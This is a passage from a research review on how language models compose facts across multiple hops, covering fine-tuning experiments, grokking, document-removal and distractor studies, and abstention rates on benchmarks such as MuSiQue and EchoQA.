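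*Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that written reasoning helps models retrieve facts they otherwise couldn't, partly because the additional tokens allow more computation. It attributes most of the gain to better recall rather than to breaking multi-hop questions into parts. But recall can't be the whole difficulty, because Greenblatt found that models were better at adding up the answers to several separate questions than at chaining the same number of hops. Both tasks require several facts, but in a chain the model can't look for the second until it has found the first.

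When Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, the gap between prompt and memory reappeared. Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of all the possible values for each hop. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Greenblatt points out that the tables reduce each hop to matching strings, so this version requires no knowledge of the world.

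### Teaching a model two new facts

When a test uses famous facts, researchers can't be sure what a model's training data included about them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning models (training finished models further) on invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

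They invented 693 such couples. For 450 of them, the training data contained the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings.

Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts and did well on the test when they wrote out the steps, but they scored at chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and it was no higher than that of a city taken from another question.

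Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure by changing how the model was trained. A model has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so the marriage should be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck. They trained the marriages into the first 12 layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay when it read "Russ's spouse" didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the couples it trained on but not for new ones.

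Llama did much better when the facts appeared together. With both facts in the prompt, among the facts of ten other couples, it scored above chance without fine-tuning. It also scored above chance when every training document stated both facts about a couple. The result for training documents is weaker evidence of composition because, as the researchers acknowledge, a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can teach the model to link the two directly, so that it looks up the answer instead of combining two facts.

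An appendix to the study reports tests with distractors between the two facts in those training documents. Adding details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, left accuracy about the same. Other documents listed several marriages first and the birthplaces afterwards, so that facts about other couples separated Russ's marriage from Hay's birthplace. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance with three other couples, and was at chance with ten, though the correct city was still slightly more probable than a random one.

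This seems to count against the idea that distractors in training data encourage composition, but a model that only associated Russ with nearby cities would also do worse as the number of cities grew. The above-chance result with three other couples doesn't prove composition either, since a model that remembered the document's four cities and picked one at random would be right a quarter of the time. Balesni and colleagues don't compare their results with that baseline.

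The last experiment gives the clearest evidence of latent composition. Researchers taught Llama one invented fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining (the original, general training) for a second, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It directly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No training text could have linked the fictional Nadia to Odersky, so the model can't have memorised these answers. But 20% is well below the 65% it would have reached if it had always combined the facts it knew.

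### The bridge entity's two roles

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. A latent two-hop question requires the same internal state to work as both, which training on single facts doesn't teach. A chain of thought solves the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it like any other word.

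Experiments on small networks trained from scratch on artificial facts support a version of this idea and trace the problem to the second hop. The network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* learned every fact individually, but its training data combined only some of them in two-hop examples. It could later answer new two-hop questions when the first fact had appeared only on its own in training, but it always failed when this was true of the second fact.

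The network did find the bridge entity in these failed cases, but its upper layers had learned only to turn an answer into a word. That is enough for single-fact questions, because the lower layers have already found the answer. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must use the bridge entity to look up another fact. After the researchers trained the upper layers further on single facts, supplied as internal states instead of words, the network did substantially better on the questions it had failed.

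Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, describe the same limit in terms of storage. In the network they studied, the lower layers retrieved the first fact and the upper layers retrieved the second. Layers can't share what they store, so a fact used in both positions has to be stored twice. Training doesn't push the network to store the second copy unless some example uses the fact in the second position.

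This could explain why Balesni and colleagues succeeded when only the first fact was new. Pretraining text probably often uses Scala's creator as the second fact, in phrases such as "the creator of his favourite language", but no text had used Hay's birthplace that way. It doesn't explain why storing the birthplaces in later layers failed. The upper layers stored the fact but had learned to retrieve it from the word "Hay" in the input, not from the internal state that "Russ's spouse" produces, so the mismatch between the two roles would remain.

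Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that training data alone can correct the problem. They repeated each single fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved it into the position that a second hop normally occupies. Their network could then compose facts that had never appeared in any two-hop example. This required training on two-hop examples of other facts, and using the new format for both those facts and the facts under test. When only some of the test facts had the new format, composition was only partly successful. The main experiment used an artificial world of 200 entities, and it is unknown whether ordinary text could provide the same kind of training.

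### Exposure to composed facts

Karmim and colleagues tested the effect of exposure in English sentences. They split 100,000 invented people into two equal groups. The training text included an ordinary biography of everyone, but it also included combined facts for only one group. Some of the combined facts left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The researchers also wrote the facts as structured triples and compared nine mixtures of these formats.

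For people in the exposed group, the best mixture gave 76% accuracy on two-hop questions that the model had not practised in fine-tuning. Sentences that named the bridge had no effect on their own (2% accuracy), while sentences that omitted it raised accuracy to 54%. For the other group, no mixture raised accuracy above 2%. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for both groups.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to composed text is necessary, but that it produces associations about particular people rather than a reusable skill. Consistent with this, the model in the best mixture answered 76% of two-hop questions correctly overall, but only 60% of those for which it knew both single facts. A model that composed its answers should do better when it knows both facts, so it probably answered some of the questions by looking up combined facts that the training text had stated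 outright.

Venuto and Venuto's result also weakens the claim that composed examples are necessary. Their network composed facts that had not appeared in any composed training example, so the requirement was training on each fact in the second-hop position, which composed text is one way to provide.

### When composing is cheaper than memorising

Wang and colleagues observed a network switch from looking up answers to composing facts. They trained it on single facts and on two-hop facts derived from them, then tested it on derived facts it had not seen. After about 14,000 training steps, it had learned the training examples almost perfectly but got at most 9.2% of the new ones right. After around 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on the new examples approached 100%, a form of late generalisation called grokking. Before grokking, the network mostly went straight from the question to a memorised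 answer. During grokking, the internal state for the bridge entity, which links the two facts, gained a much stronger influence on the answer. This indicates that the network had begun to use the bridge entity.

The speed of the switch depended on the ratio of derived to single facts in the training data. With *N* single facts and a ratio of *φ*, a network that memorises everything has to store *N* + *φN* facts, while one that composes stores each single fact at most twice, or at most 2*N* in total. At the ratio of 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main example, memorising means storing 8.2*N* facts. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new examples before it had finished learning the training set. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not speed up the switch.

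*Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which tries to bring the effect to real-world questions, puts the threshold ratio of derived to single facts at about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast generalisation in small networks. Balesni and colleagues' training data had a ratio of only 0.5, with two single facts and one derived fact per couple. By Wang and colleagues' way of counting, memorising these takes three stored facts per couple, and composing also takes three, because the marriage is stored once and the birthplace twice. Balesni and colleagues' models therefore had nothing to gain from composing. The models also went through the data only once, so they had no chance to grok. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the low ratio may have mattered, but note that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a high enough ratio.

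In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a network moved from lookup to composition because of the number of answers it would otherwise have had to memorise. The experiment did not involve withholding evidence or adding distractors. A model can also use both routes at once. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and others, which found a two-hop circuit operating alongside a shortcut.

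### How much data longer chains need

Models need many more training questions to learn to compose facts as the number of hops increases. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small networks on 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as instructor and teacher. About 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new ones. Three-hop questions required ten times as many, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. The set of single facts stayed the same, so adding questions also raised the ratio of derived to single facts.

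Four-hop questions required more training examples mainly because relations could be combined in more ways, rather than because the chain was longer. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to combine two of them and 160,000 ways to combine four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

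The trained network looked up the bridge entities one after another in successive layers, which supports the idea that depth limits composition. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth when the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, doesn't depend on whom the question is about. For some sets of relations, such a network needs at least *k*/(8*pdH*) layers to answer *k*-hop questions, where *p* is the numerical precision in bits, *d* the width of the network and *H* the number of attention heads. For a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, the bound is far less than one layer at four hops. The theorem shows that depth has to grow with the number of hops if everything else stays fixed, but it can't explain why real models fail at three or four hops.

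The order of the training examples greatly affected how many the network needed. When it learned two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it needed five times the original number of four-hop examples instead of a hundred times. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped only a little. The gradual order let the network build the early lookups in its lower layers before it had to learn the later ones.

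## What happens when a document the answer needs is removed from the prompt?

Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts from the prompt far better than facts from memory, so removing a document should lower accuracy even when the model has memorised the fact it states. The size of the drop is also a clue to how the model was answering, because a model that combines facts from the prompt needs every gold document, while one that looks the answer up in a single passage needs only that passage.

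### Removing the first hop

Huang and colleagues ran this test on the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set. For each question, they removed the gold document for the first hop and kept the others, including the one that contains the answer. For the *Imagine* question, they would remove the passage about who performed the song and keep Lennon's biography. They also asked the model the first-hop question without any documents, to test whether it could recall the missing fact.

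The table shows their results on two-hop questions for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with 7.6 billion weights. The model answered directly, wrote a chain of thought first, or answered after fine-tuning on about 20,000 MuSiQue training questions. The last column is the accuracy after the removal divided by the accuracy before it.

| Did the model know the missing fact? | Method | All documents | First document removed | Accuracy retained |
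|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Direct answer | 26.0% | 20.8% | 80% |
| No | Chain of thought | 40.3% | 14.8% | 37% |
| No | Fine-tuned | 63.9% | 36.2% | 57% |
| Yes | Direct answer | 33.6% | 33.3% | 99% |
| Yes | Chain of thought | 40.2% | 30.0% | 75% |
| Yes | Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 52.2% | 91% |

With every method, the model kept more of its accuracy when it could recall the missing fact. It probably combined that fact with the remaining document, despite the instruction to use only the search results. With a chain of thought, the model was about equally accurate on both groups of questions when all the documents were present (40.3% and 40.2%). If shortcuts worked equally often in both groups, memory would account for about 15 of the 30 points the model scored after the removal on questions whose missing fact it could recall.

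But Huang and colleagues didn't assign questions to the groups at random. A model tends to recall facts about famous people and places, and for those it may also recall the second fact or the answer to the whole question. Qwen answered 8.3% of all the questions correctly without any documents, or about 200. The percentages in the table imply that the group with known facts contained about 393 two-hop questions, and that the model answered about 118 of them correctly by chain of thought after the removal. The results don't show how many of the 200 were among those 118, so recall of whole answers could explain very few of the 118 or, in principle, all of them.

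The results for the group with unknown facts suggest that the model uses shortcuts. It had neither the document nor, apparently, any memory of the missing fact, yet it retained 37% of its accuracy with a chain of thought and 57% after fine-tuning. A model that relied on finding the only marriage in the prompt would produce this result.

There are two other explanations, and under either one the model could still have combined the facts to reach its answer. The model was asked for the first fact only once, and it might fail that question but recall the fact when Lennon's biography is in the prompt. The fact may also still be in the prompt, since the biography could easily mention that Lennon performed *Imagine*. MuSiQue's own unanswerable questions guard against this, but Huang and colleagues removed only the gold document.

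When the model didn't know the first fact, writing out a chain of thought raised accuracy by 14 points with all the documents present but lowered it by 6 points with the first one missing. The written steps may have made the model follow the chain and stop at the missing fact. It might then have given the sensible reply that the documents didn't name the performer, but the scoring counts only correct answers, so it treats that reply the same as a wrong name.

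Fine-tuning made the model better at answering without the first document. On questions with an unknown first fact, it raised accuracy over direct answering by 38 points when all the documents were present and by 15 points when the first was missing, so about 40% of the gain didn't depend on that document. Some of this 40% may come from learning the wording of MuSiQue's answers, and some from learning to pick the most likely answer in the last passage. All the training questions were answerable, so training didn't reward declining. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained only on sufficient evidence never abstained when part of the evidence was missing.

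These results can't show that the model switched from lookup to composition, because removing the first document leaves the shortcut available. If the model was composing facts from the prompt before the removal and now recalls the first fact from memory, it is still composing and has only changed where it gets that fact.

### Longer questions lose less

On questions with three or four hops, removing the first document often made little difference, and accuracy sometimes rose. On questions whose first fact it couldn't recall, the fine-tuned model's accuracy went from 57.7% to 54.4% at three hops and from 56.2% to 57.2% at four. When the model could recall the first fact and wrote a chain of thought, its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.7% at three hops and from 20.7% to 23.9% at four. Flan-T5 xl, an older type of model with 3 billion weights, gained the most, rising from 36.6% to 53.7% on three-hop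 questions whose first fact it could recall.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models can't tell when a chain of evidence is broken, that they fall back on memory, and that retrieved text may sometimes do harm. Some of the gains are too small to support any conclusion. The study doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages imply that Qwen knew the first fact for about 214 of the 760 three-hop questions and 92 of the 405 four-hop questions. If so, each of the two gains at four hops is a difference of three questions.

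The three-hop gain with a chain of thought is larger, at about 19 questions. But on the same questions, accuracy fell slightly for direct answers (30.8% to 29.0%) and rose slightly for the fine-tuned model (40.7% to 41.6%). If the missing document had been harmful in itself, removing it should have helped with all three methods.

A model that stays just as accurate without the first document may still be combining several passages. Suppose the question asks where the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was born. Without the passage about the song, the prompt still includes Lennon's biography, which names Ono, and Ono's biography, which names Tokyo. The model can guess that the performer is Lennon because his is the only marriage it finds, then reason through the remaining two steps, from Lennon to Ono and from Ono to Tokyo.

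Ratings by Joren and colleagues suggest that many of MuSiQue's original contexts may already have lacked enough information to answer the question, which would shrink the effect of removing a document.

### The position of the remaining documents

Other experiments by Huang and colleagues kept all the gold documents but changed their positions. Qwen processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. If Lennon's biography comes before the passage about *Imagine*, Qwen has to process the biography before reaching the text that shows Lennon is relevant.

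After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.4 points higher than with the original order when the gold documents followed the order of the hops, and 2.4 points lower when they were in reverse. The training data had no such order, so training on ordered documents doesn't explain the effect. Without fine-tuning, the same order helped some models and hurt others. Changing the network so that every word in the prompt could draw on every other word, and then fine-tuning it, raised accuracy from 58.0% to 63.0% and reduced the effect of order.

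If a model uses only one document, the order of the others shouldn't affect its answer, so these results suggest that the fine-tuned model linked information across documents. However, putting the documents in hop order also moves the one with the answer closer to the end of the prompt, where the researchers found that models attend most.

Their test of distance avoids this problem. They fixed the answer document at the end, kept the gold documents in hop order, and put zero to five distractors between each pair. Without fine-tuning, Qwen's accuracy generally fell as the gaps widened. The positions of the earlier gold documents shouldn't have mattered if Qwen had read only the last passage, so this is better evidence that it sometimes combined the documents. It isn't conclusive, because widening the gaps also puts distractors next to the answer document. The fine-tuned models were less sensitive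 to distance. They may have been better at linking distant passages or, as their results without the first document suggest, depended less on the early ones.

The researchers also measured how Qwen spread its attention over the documents. When it answered correctly, the words of its answer attended most to the last-hop document. Its attention was more even when it was wrong. The researchers used this pattern to select answers. They shuffled the documents 20 times for each question and kept the answer with the highest peak of attention on any one document, which raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%.

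Removing the first document barely changed the attention from the answer to the last one. On three- and four-hop questions, attention to all the remaining documents stayed nearly the same. We can't conclude from this that the model never used the first document, because lookup and composition both end by copying the answer from the last passage, so both would produce high attention there. Information about the performer could also have reached the words of Lennon's biography in earlier layers, and measuring attention from the answer words would miss it. Activation patching would be a better test of whether the model used the first document.

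### When memory has to supply a fact

Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether models use memory to complete a partial context. To build their benchmark, EchoQA, they first asked a model for single facts and kept only those it got right. They then built questions that need one of these facts and one from the prompt. One of the MuSiQue questions asks which state contains the city where the sports complex Ciudad Deportiva is located. The prompt says the complex is in Nuevo Laredo, and the model has to recall that Nuevo Laredo is in Tamaulipas. The questions are multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option.

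On all four datasets used to build EchoQA, the models did worse with the partial context than with both facts in the prompt. The researchers had checked that the models knew the missing fact, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

The models also often answered "unknown". The next table shows how often they did so on questions about invented organisms. The neutral instruction was to combine the given information with their own knowledge. The stronger one was that the information was insufficient and they should use their own knowledge.

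| Model | No context | Partial context, neutral instruction | Partial context, stronger instruction | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |

Most of the models chose "unknown" more often when the context contained one of the two facts they needed than when they had no such context. This counts against the hypothesis that missing evidence makes models more likely to combine facts, since they had one fact in the context and the other in memory but did not combine them. The exception is o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering), which chose "unknown" less often with the partial context.

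On the organism questions, most models were also less accurate with the partial context than with none. Cheng and colleagues examined 200 questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without context but got wrong with it. In 93.5% of these cases, the model relied on the context and the answer options, even responding that it lacked the information it needed. Without context, it could guess from the organism's name, for instance that a "dogcat" would resemble dogs and cats. The partial context had therefore replaced some guesses with refusals, so the drop in accuracy from no context to partial context overstates the damage to recall. The comparison with both facts in the prompt avoids this problem. On the MuSiQue questions, which are harder to guess this way, models did better with the partial context than with none.

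The effect of the instructions suggests that the facts were still available in memory. A further test paired an irrelevant context with questions that needed only one remembered fact. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50% of them under the neutral instruction, but for only 0.5% when told to first write down what it knew. Cheng and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant, because its examples call for either the context or memory and rarely both.

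### Answering without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues didn't delete documents. They used their sufficiency ratings to compare how models answered existing questions. On MuSiQue, the models they tested gave the following shares of correct answers:

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 40% |
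| Gemma 2 27B | 23% | 10% |

The two columns cover different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of removing a document. Still, they show that correct answers are common even when the evidence is incomplete. Joren and colleagues think what the models already knew explains most of these correct answers, although they found many even after excluding the questions a model could answer without documents.

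Some of the remaining correct answers seem to combine information from the prompt with facts the model remembers. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to recall the role. Joren and colleagues list this as one of eight ways a model can be right without enough evidence, but they don't report how often each occurred.

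When the models weren't right, they often gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. On a smaller set of difficult, hand-labelled questions, the models abstained on 50–73% of the questions with insufficient context, answered 15–40% wrongly and got 8–23% right.

Supplying documents also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, since the main prompt with documents asked for an accurate and concise answer and didn't mention declining.

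This finding seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' result that models said "unknown" more often when they had a partial context. But EchoQA listed "unknown" among the answers, and how often a model abstains may depend on whether the prompt offers that option. EchoQA also used facts that the models knew, so declining was a mistake, whereas the models had good reason to decline many of Joren and colleagues' questions.

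The same problem affects tests that remove every document. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that accuracy on MuSiQue fell almost to zero in such a test, and that most of the models replied "Unanswerable".

The study concludes that its models relied on the documents rather than memory. But declining to answer doesn't show that a model couldn't recall the answer. An empty prompt also makes the lack of evidence far more obvious than a single missing document does.

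*MemoReason* includes questions whose answers aren't in the document, and compares documents about real people and places with documents about invented ones. If models answer such questions from memory, they should refuse more often when the names are invented, but the results were mixed. On questions that required reasoning, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-3 7B correctly refused 4.2 points more often with invented names, but the reasoning version did so 5.5 points less often. GPT-OSS 20B showed no clear change.

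A model that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used a rating of whether the context was sufficient, together with the model's own confidence, to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share they got right by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

### Deleting one example from a puzzle

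In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed evidence from linguistics puzzles and gave the altered puzzles to three models available in March 2026. Each puzzle lists phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples are meant to contain everything the solver needs. The 53 puzzles came from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and had 16 examples on average.

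To choose which example to delete, the researchers defined a Question Damage Score. The score of example *j*, written *D*<sub>Q</sub>(*j*), is the number of questions that need at least one word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two questions need that word, so the third example scores 2. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring example from each puzzle and, in a separate version, a random one.

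The prompt told the models to use only the puzzle and to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer a question. Deleting the highest-scoring example had little effect on average scores:

| Model | Full puzzle | Highest-scoring example deleted | All examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 27.0% |

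Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. The averages understate the effect because a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. The last column shows that the models needed the examples, though they could answer some questions without any.

The models rarely abstained because of a deletion. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never did so, Gemini did so twice and Claude 21 times. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't depend on the damage done. These figures include only abstentions on whole puzzles, so they may miss cases where a model declined only the damaged question.

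Majmudar and Filatova also asked the models whether the original answers were still valid for the altered puzzles. Gemini answered no for 33 of the 46 puzzles that had lost a needed word. On 21 puzzles, it scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and on seven of these it scored higher. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% on the original to 90% on the altered version.

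Majmudar and Filatova suggest memorised puzzles, knowledge of related languages and inference from the remaining examples as possible explanations, but don't claim to distinguish between them. Several of the 21 cases are weak evidence for any of these, including a puzzle on which Gemini scored zero both times. The models also attempted each version only once, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

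The Pali puzzle shows that the damage score can also be too strict. With the third example gone, *hoti* still appears in one of the two questions counted as damaged. That question asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god. A solver can work out that the remaining word means "is", then use it in the other question. Gemini scored 88% on this puzzle with and without the example. If it solved the damaged questions this way, the deletion made it reason from less direct evidence, but it could have got the same score by knowing some Pali.

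### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with versions that had only ordinary instruction training, and found that the reasoning models tended to be worse at declining to answer when information was missing. They usually identified the missing information early in their chain of thought, yet they wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a model recognises that a problem lacks information but still gives an unsupported answer.

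A model that writes a long chain of thought after a needed document is removed may therefore have identified the missing fact and guessed it, so the length alone doesn't show that the model reached its answer by combining facts.

Asking models to abstain helps only partly. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested models on questions about page images and found that the instruction made them refuse more unanswerable questions but also more answerable ones. Having them reason before deciding recovered some of the lost answers, but they still refused answerable questions much more often than without the instruction.

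None of these 2026 studies repeats Huang and colleagues' comparison of known and unknown first hops, so the best evidence on that point still comes from small models released in 2024 or earlier. A repeat on current models could also make the shortcut less useful, for example by mentioning two marriages in the prompt and leaving out who performed *Imagine*. The model would then need to recall the performer to choose between them.

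## What do distractors in the prompt do to multi-step reasoning?

Adding distractors, unlike removing a document, leaves every needed fact in the prompt. A model that combines facts carefully should therefore answer as well as before, but in most experiments accuracy falls. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems to create a test set called GSM-IC, and the accuracy of the models of the time dropped sharply. It helped to instruct the model to ignore irrelevant information, or to sample several answers and keep the most common one (self-consistency).

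How much distractors harm multi-step reasoning depends on what they contain. Random text rarely contains a plausible wrong answer, but text on the same topic may. A distractor chain contains a wrong answer and reasoning steps that lead to it.

### Random text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven benchmarks, including MuSiQue. They compared clean prompts with prompts that also contained random documents, random chat histories or hard negatives, which are texts that look relevant but don't help to answer the question. For MuSiQue, the hard negatives were the dataset's own distractor paragraphs. The MuSiQue scores were:

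| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

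Random documents lowered the models' scores by 2 to 15 points. The models probably lost few of these points by picking the wrong candidate, because a random document seldom contains anything that could pass for the answer. They may have had trouble finding the gold documents among the others, or used them less reliably after finding them.

Random text can also affect accuracy on individual questions much more than it affects average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) before questions from four benchmarks of general knowledge and problem solving. For GPT-5.5, this changed average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. But the model got better at some questions and worse at others, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

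Two measures describe how accuracy changes on individual questions. Instability is the average size of the change per question, whether up or down. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, five go from always right to always wrong, five go the other way, and the rest don't change. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10 percentage points and worst-tail degradation is 50.

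Mistral Large 3 came close to this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its average score fell by only 3 points, but its instability was 11.3% and its worst-tail degradation was 53.2%. GPT-5.5's instability was at most 4.9% on any benchmark, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2%. Sometimes the average changed more, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's GPQA score rose by 8.5 points after meaningless text was added to the prompt.

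Models' answers vary between attempts at the same prompt, so some apparent changes are noise. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them. They estimated how much instability chance alone would produce and subtracted it.

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero between models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model was somewhat more likely to change on questions it had been unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether it would improve or get worse. Writing out a chain of thought made answers steadier, reducing GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%.

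These benchmarks don't separate the hops of a question, so the changes can't show whether a model switched from lookup to composition. The changes do make single runs hard to trust. If a model gets a two-hop question wrong without distractors and right with them, the distractors may have led it to compose the answer, or it may have been unsure of the question and reacted to any change in the prompt. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to repeat each question many times and include random text as a control.

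### Text on the same topic

In Lee and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, hard negatives hurt every model's performance more than random documents did, though the difference was small for DeepSeek-R1. Hard negatives often describe other entities of the type the question asks for, so they can supply plausible wrong answers.

With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro probably made the same mistake repeatedly rather than guessing among a few candidates. For most benchmarks, Lee and colleagues report the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, with eight attempts unless the benchmark's makers had set another number. A model that picked at random among three candidates each time would be right at least once in eight attempts 96% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.4.

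Some of these figures may be unreliable. In Joren and colleagues' tests, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least half of the MuSiQue questions correctly, even though the contexts for those questions normally include distractors, so its successor's fall to 37.4 is surprising. The prompt or the scoring may have contributed. The paper that reports this fall also gives untrained Qwen3 30B a score of 46.5 with hard negatives in its training experiments but 22.2 in its main results, and doesn't explain the difference.

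Hard negatives sometimes did less harm than random documents. On MultihopRAG, a benchmark of questions about several news articles, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents but only to 63.3 with hard negatives. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 81.0 with random documents and to 33.0 with hard negatives.

A small number of hard distractors may cause most of the loss in performance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) gradually replaced easy or random passages with hard ones. Across models and datasets, the first 10% of hard distractors caused a disproportionate share of the total loss. Prompt length can't explain this because it stayed fixed. But each question had only one gold passage, so the result concerns finding a single fact rather than combining two.

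Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested distractors that compete with a particular hop. They first discarded every question that a model could answer with any of its gold documents missing, which removes shortcuts that other tests leave in. They then gave the model, mainly Gemma 3 27B, two gold documents that could be in different languages. In one example, an English document says that Shirley Temple played a certain role, and a French document states which government post she held.

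They also asked about each hop separately. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, 33% of the correct two-hop answers were to questions where the model failed the first hop but passed the second, compared with 7% when everything was in English. The model apparently still used the first document, even though it couldn't name the bridge entity when asked, which suggests these answers weren't simply shortcuts. The filter had already removed questions that the second document could answer alone. And when the researchers deleted words and measured how the probability of the right answer changed, the first document accounted for at least a third of the combined effect.

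The distractor test used only these puzzling cases. The researchers placed a growing number of distractor documents between the two gold documents, either on the same topic as the first-hop document or unrelated to it. Both kinds lowered the F1 score, and same-topic ones lowered it more. Putting the second-hop document before the first-hop document lowered it further.

The model had answered all these questions correctly at the start, so almost any change to the prompt would have lowered the score. It is more informative that distractors resembling the first-hop document lowered the score more than those resembling the answer document. This would be unlikely if the model read only the answer document, so it suggests that the model needed the bridge and sometimes took it from the wrong document. However, the test doesn't rule out the possibility that documents on the first hop's topic also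 happened to contain rival answers.

### Distractor chains

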